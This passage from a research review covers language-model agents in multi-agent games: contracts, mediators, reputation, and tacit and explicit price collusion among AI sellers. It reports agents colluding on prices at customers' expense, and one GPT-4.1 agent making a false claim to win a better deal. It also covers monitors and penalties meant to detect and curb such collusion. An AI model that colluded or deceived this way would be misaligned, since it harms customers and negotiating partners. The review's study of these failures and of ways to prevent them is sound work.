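Contracts in ordinary language did the most harm on boards where each player needed the other. With these contracts, both players finished in 46% of games on those boards, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a coded one. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed help with four, so they had to arrange the rest during play. Agents with a coded contract made an average of 1.4 further arrangements per game, compared with only 0.7 for agents with an ordinary-language contract. When agents with ordinary-language contracts declined to trade, 94% of their explanations cited the contract, compared with 74% under coded contracts. They apparently treated an incomplete agreement as if it covered everything they needed.

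Misreading by the judge seems a less likely cause, because Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among the 1,155 moves it approved. But that check would miss moves that the judge refused even though the contract covered them.

Agents negotiating a contract accepted one 86% of the time on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did so only 67% of the time. Refusing did them little harm, because they broke just 1% of their promises to each other even without a contract.

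Other agents signed contracts based on false claims, which a program that enforces contracts does not check. In one negotiation between two GPT-4.1 agents, neither could finish alone, but Blue claimed that it could and demanded an extra green chip. Red accepted the claim and agreed to give Blue the chip, but asked for a third blue chip in return.

### Mediators that propose a compromise

A mediator can help parties find terms they might not find themselves. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a mediator for large groups that want to agree on a text. Each participant starts as a coalition of one with an ideal sentence. The mediator repeatedly suggests that two coalitions merge around a new sentence, until one coalition contains a majority.

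The mediator prompts GPT-3.5 to write ten candidate sentences, each at most 15 words long, that combine the two coalitions' current sentences. A second program converts every sentence into a list of 512 numbers, which should be similar for sentences with similar meanings. The mediator then averages the lists for the two coalitions' sentences, weighted by coalition size, and proposes the candidate closest to that average. If one coalition has three members and the other has one, the average lies a quarter of the way from the larger coalition's sentence to the smaller one's.

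Members accept a proposal if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. In an example with three parties, A, B and C, the status quo is at a distance of 6 from B's ideal and 8 from C's. The mediator finds a compromise at a distance of 1 from each of these ideals. B and C both accept it and form a majority, so the process ends without A voting on it.

In simulations about how to address global warming, the mediator needed an average of 4.8 rounds to reach a majority with its best prompt. It needed 7.5 when GPT-3.5 wrote only one candidate per round and 41.8 when it wrote random sentences. Some simulations never produced a majority when members rejected anything worse than the status quo and could leave a coalition only if enough of the others also approved.

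In these tests, GPT-3.5 wrote the ideal sentences and a formula determined the votes. No people or language-model negotiators took part. The formula used the same measure of distance that the mediator used to choose its proposals, so the results show that the mediator can find sentences that score well on this measure. The tests did not measure whether anyone would accept those sentences, and two sentences can be similar in wording but differ on the point that matters.

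*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested a mediator on language-model agents in six multi-party scenarios adapted from Harvard negotiation exercises. The mediator watched the conversation and decided when to step in and what to say. In the hardest setting, where the parties held firm positions, consensus rose by 10.65% with a mediator designed around theories of social intelligence and by 7.01% with a generic one. GPT-4.1 measured consensus from what the agents said. People checked samples of the transcripts and scores, but they did not negotiate. The measure does not show whether the agents would have kept their agreements.

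*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) comes closer to practical use. Its two studies compared an AI mediator with a human one in a roommate conflict. The AI system prepares each side in private before the joint session, so the studies do not test AI-written compromises.

### Reputations and the choice of partners

An agent may keep a promise that nobody enforces if it would lose future partners by breaking it. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a system called RepuNet in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. They used groups of 20 agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described half of the agents as self-interested and half as altruistic, and the agents played in pairs with the same payoffs as the fishing fleets.

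After each meeting, an agent writes a short description of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It also updates a similar assessment of itself. Each agent keeps its own private records. An agent can pass on its opinion as gossip to another agent, which judges how credible the gossip is before updating its own record. Agents use their records to decide which agents they are willing to meet again.

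The researchers also used a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game, and ran each scenario with parts of the system removed. The table shows the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds.

| System | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
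| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and two other models gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. If all 20 agents played equally often, a cooperation rate of 93% means that most of the self-interested ones cooperated too.

Gossip added at most four percentage points to the effect of an agent's own records. It may have given agents little warning, since about 90% of it was positive in the energy-saving scenario. Agents may also have cooperated because they feared losing partners, or because the system kept asking them to assess their own reputation and so reminded them how they ought to behave. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes.

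In Sarker and colleagues' experiment, private trust scores did little to stop a saboteur. One reason may be that the committee's membership was fixed, so agents could not avoid a member they distrusted, as they could if they chose their own partners.

### What each solution needs

A fine on overfishing requires someone who can verify the catch and collect the money. The fleets could do without fines if they had a mediator they trusted to control their boats. Suppose the mediator announces that it will keep both fleets to the limit if both hand over control, but will overfish on behalf of a fleet that hands over control alone. If one fleet has handed over control, the other earns 3 by doing the same and only 1 by overfishing independently. If one fleet overfishes independently, the other earns 1 whether it uses the mediator or not. A fleet therefore never earns less by using the mediator than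 by overfishing independently.

Fleets that are likely to keep meeting may not need an enforcer or a mediator, because each can retaliate if the other cheats. When fleets change partners, reputation can keep the threat of retaliation in place, but only if future partners find out what a fleet has done.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these solutions across six model configurations and four games, one of which had three players. Every agent's goal was to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design, the group voted, and the agents played under the winning design. In the table, 0% means agents earned as much as they would if everyone defected, and 100% means as much as if everyone cooperated.

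| Solution | What it needs | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% |
| Reputation with changing partners | Records that future partners can see | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | A good chance of meeting again | 59% |
| Mediator that acts for the players | A third party that all of them trust | 70% |
| Contract with payments between players | Verifiable acts and an enforcer | 80% |

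All of these solutions can in theory sustain full cooperation in these games, but reputation worked poorly in practice. It worked worse when agents could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. Agents even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. RepuNet's cooperation rates were much higher, but its agents could choose their partners, and half of them had altruistic instructions in the prisoner's dilemma, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

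Mediation did worse than contracts largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the two weakest models, often failed to delegate their decision to the mediator. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, repetition, mediation and contracts all came within about 1% of full cooperation.

### Enforcing an unfair deal

Enforcement protects unfair terms as well as fair ones. The fleets could sign a contract that lets one overfish if it pays the other 1.5 to stay within the limit. The first would then earn 3.5 and the second 1.5, both more than the 1 each gets without an agreement. A large enough fine for breaking the contract would make this deal as stable as one that gives each fleet 3.

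CT-Bench agents wrote many one-sided contracts. On 39% of the unequal boards, a points contract entitled only one player to any points, and for the two Qwen models the figure was 74%. In one negotiation, a GPT-4.1 agent that could finish alone demanded 20 points for one red chip and settled for 18, while promising none of its own points. When Wyse and colleagues let GPT-4.1 agents see each other's position and chips, the stronger player's average net gain from the contract rose from 5.1 points to 12.9.

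The weaker player may still be right to sign. If it needed only one red chip and took a six-step route, the contract for 18 points would leave it with 57 points instead of none. A rule against lopsided contracts could leave it with no deal.

The objection is stronger when a party signs because of a mistake or a lie, since it can no longer walk away once it learns the truth. The objection also applies to agents that are too generous. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 56% of the gain from full cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' games, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114%. Full cooperation produced the highest total in all four games, so any gain above 100% came at another player's expense.

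## When does cooperation among agents harm outsiders?

Sellers who cooperate with one another usually do so at their customers' expense. In the earlier quantity game, two firms that restrict their output raise their combined profit by 4. The customers' surplus, which is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, falls from 32 to 18, so the total gain to firms and customers falls by 10. This loss can occur even when the firms agree unanimously, because the customers have no vote.

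Collusion among sellers is explicit if they agree in words to keep prices high, and tacit if they keep prices high only by watching and responding to one another's prices. The distinction matters in law because competition rules generally target agreements. Language-model agents make the distinction harder to apply, since several merchants could each ask an agent to maximise profit and end up charging high prices without agreeing on anything.

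### Sellers with a chat channel

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested what happens when sellers can talk among themselves. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In every round, each seller could name an asking price and each buyer a bid. A program matched bids with asking prices as in Erdogan and colleagues' auction, and each trade took place at the midpoint between the two. In some sessions, each seller could also message all the other sellers once a round.

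The researchers then added outside pressure to the sessions with chat. In one version, the company's chief executive warned sellers in a message that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if their margins were poor. In another, an overseer read the sellers' messages and, if it found clear collusion, limited every message to five characters.

The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average margin. The ten agents could have made at most 150 trades.

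| Sellers' situation | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Trades (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 | $613 | 80 |
| Chat | $90.52 | $451 | 45 |
| Chat and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 60 |
| Chat and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 25 |
| Chat, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 30 |

When sellers could chat with one another, their private reasoning contained more plans to coordinate, and their asking prices moved closer together. One seller wrote to the others, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". But the sellers with chat earned less in total, apparently because they held out for prices that buyers refused, and each missed trade lost $20 of possible gain. Buyers also gained less with chat, a roughly estimated total of $400 compared with about $1,000 without it. With only ten sessions per condition, the differences in price and profit could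 be due to chance.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price and anything higher as a sign of collusion. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would balance supply and demand. A price of $91 gives sellers more of the surplus but does not show that they colluded.

The choice of model also had no clear effect on prices. They averaged $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 with a mixture, and the margins of error overlap.

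The chief executive's message had a much clearer effect, leaving buyers with less than $4 of the $20 gain from each trade, though it did not make the sellers richer. The message rewarded a high price per trade, so sellers who made a few expensive trades were following it. The overseer lowered prices when it acted alone, perhaps partly because it soon stopped the sellers from holding a conversation. The overseer made almost no difference once the chief executive had threatened the sellers.

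### High prices without messages

Sellers can also reach high prices without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profit, but not the formula for demand. The prompt did not mention collusion or that the agent's rival was a computer program.

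If each seller maximised its own single-period profit, both would charge 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92. The researchers compared two prompts that asked for long-run profit, one of which included a reminder that a seller who undercuts its competitor typically sells more. Prices exceeded 1.47 with both prompts, averaging 1.69 with the reminder and more without it. Without the reminder, profits came close to the monopoly level. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents without it also said in all 20 tests that undercutting would increase sales. A firm could therefore raise its prices without intending to, through the wording of its prompt.

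Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents were setting prices to avoid a price war. To test this, they went back to earlier points in recorded games, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The plans therefore affect prices, but each change is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

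The effect also appears in a newer model. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the prompt without the reminder, prices averaged 1.79.

Buyers can collude against a seller in the same way. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly in auctions where the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's value, leaving the bidders no profit. With a prompt that emphasised the benefit of low bids, each bidder instead made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, so the auctioneer received about 23% less than the item was worth.

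### Does collusion survive differences between sellers?

Tacit collusion may be harder to sustain when sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by changing the time horizon in the prompt, and varied how much of their competitors' price history agents could see. They also paired a language model with a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error which price earns the most in each situation.

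| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

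The effects of patience and information fit the earlier account of repeated games, in which restraint depends on the threat of retaliation.

In a study by Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents raise prices by 22%, two short-sighted agents do not raise them, and a mixed pair raises them by 10%. The mixed pair's result is close to the 11% midpoint, which suggests that impatience lowers prices and that the mismatch has no extra effect. The figures therefore do not show what the study concludes, that a difference in patience itself disrupts collusion. The effect of impatience may also depend on how the prompt describes it. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, the average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689.

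Collusion among four sellers can be much stronger than in this experiment. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied markets of four sellers that could not communicate, using the cheapest models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. The study covered every single-model market, every two-and-two mixture, and a market with one seller of each kind, each with 20 runs of 200 periods.

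The table uses his figures to show how much sellers and customers gained per 100 potential customers. The first two rows are theoretical benchmarks.

| Market | Average price | Sellers' profit | Customers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.33 | 32.6 | 102.0 | 134.6 |
| Monopoly | 2.05 | 80.4 | 36.0 | 116.4 |
| Four Claude sellers | 1.91 | 70.6 | 49.9 | 120.5 |
| Four Gemini sellers | 2.29 | 67.3 | 23.5 | 90.8 |
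| Four DeepSeek sellers | 1.51 | 43.9 | 86.1 | 130.0 |
| Four GPT sellers | 2.62 | 25.5 | 29.0 | 54.5 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 76.4 | 35.3 | 111.7 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 33.5 | 97.8 | 131.3 |

The Claude sellers earned more than twice the competitive profit, while their customers lost about half their surplus. Mixing models did not protect customers in general, though they did much better when all four models competed. Gemini and Claude sellers together came close to the monopoly outcome. Two Gemini sellers and two DeepSeek sellers charged an average of 1.82, well above the 1.51 in the all-DeepSeek market. Across all the mixtures, sellers' profits did not differ significantly from those in single-model markets. The estimates for particular pairs are uncertain, since none of these effects remains significant after a strict correction for the number of mixtures tested.

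Lee attributes much of the pattern to sellers' opening prices and when they stop reacting. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both kept cutting prices for about 30 periods and then largely left them alone, so markets that started higher tended to settle higher.

In the market that mixed Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept the price up, but the DeepSeek sellers made more profit. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 and DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79, and the lower price attracted more customers. A regulator looking for the firm that led prices upward could therefore find one that gained less than its rivals.

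### Collusion or a pricing mistake?

Sellers can set prices so high that they reduce their own profits. Lee's GPT sellers charged far more than a monopolist would, lost customers, and earned less than they would have under competition. A successful cartel would have charged less. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half its competitive profit, but the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

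A profitable high price does not prove that a cartel is working, because a cartel needs some way to stop its members from undercutting. If all four sellers in Lee's market charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, while each of the others earns only 0.08. If the others don't respond, it can keep the extra profit. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. Prices in these markets may have stayed high because few sellers tried to undercut, rather than because undercutting was unprofitable.

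Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether sellers punish a rival's price cut in two-seller markets. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other seller's next moves in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws, so they should differ mainly because of the cut. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that also moves to 1.63 has matched the whole cut. Even under competition, a seller that only maximised its current profit would follow 29% to 44% of a cut, so only a larger response can count as punishment.

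Pairs of agents can earn the same high profits but respond differently when one agent cuts its price. Tran and Yu trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both pairs captured about 96% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. When one agent was forced to cut its price, the agents trained against the copying rival did not react, so the cut was profitable. Those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, but this was still a weak deterrent, since a 10% cut lost money in only four of nine training runs.

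Of nine models tested in the pricing game with only a prompt and no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cheating. It matched forced price cuts almost exactly, although only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Some models mainly reacted to the size of the numbers in their prompts. When the researchers multiplied all money amounts by ten, which should not affect a real strategy, Qwen3-8B's prices went from far above the monopoly level to almost exactly at it.

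In earlier work, Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and described the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment. But the estimated responses were only 0.10 and 0.02 for each unit of change in the rival's price, and firms that never punish can also produce such a pattern. The new result for GPT-5.2 is better evidence that some agents retaliate.

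Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produced them. That is true, but the remedy depends on the cause. A firm that loses money because its agent charges too much has its own reason to fix the problem, but someone else has to intervene when firms profit from a working cartel.

### Rules and sanctions

Telling agents not to collude may have little effect if collusion is still profitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written prohibition with a system of monitoring and penalties. Two models acted as firms that repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, and they could collude by dividing the products between them. Three pairs used identical models and three used different models, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

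In the first condition, the firms faced no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts included a ban on it. In the third, a public document set out which conduct was allowed, the penalties for violations, and how a firm could return to good standing. One program checked the market results for evidence of collusion, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the firms' decisions directly.

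Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with monitoring and penalties. Average severity fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale. The written ban produced no reliable improvement. These results fit the earlier example of fines on overfishing. The main measures track how firms divided the market, so they do not directly show how much customers gained.

However, Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini agents did respond to written instructions to avoid collusion. A firm might still leave such instructions out, since including them could reduce its profit.

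Penalties also require a workable test for collusion. A rule against matching a rival's price would punish ordinary competition, because competing sellers follow price cuts too. A rule against high prices would catch sellers like Lee's GPT agents, which harmed customers without forming a cartel. The forced-cut test can separate these cases in a simulation, where researchers can copy the whole market and rerun it. A regulator cannot do that with a real market, but it could require firms to test their pricing agents in a simulated one before using them.
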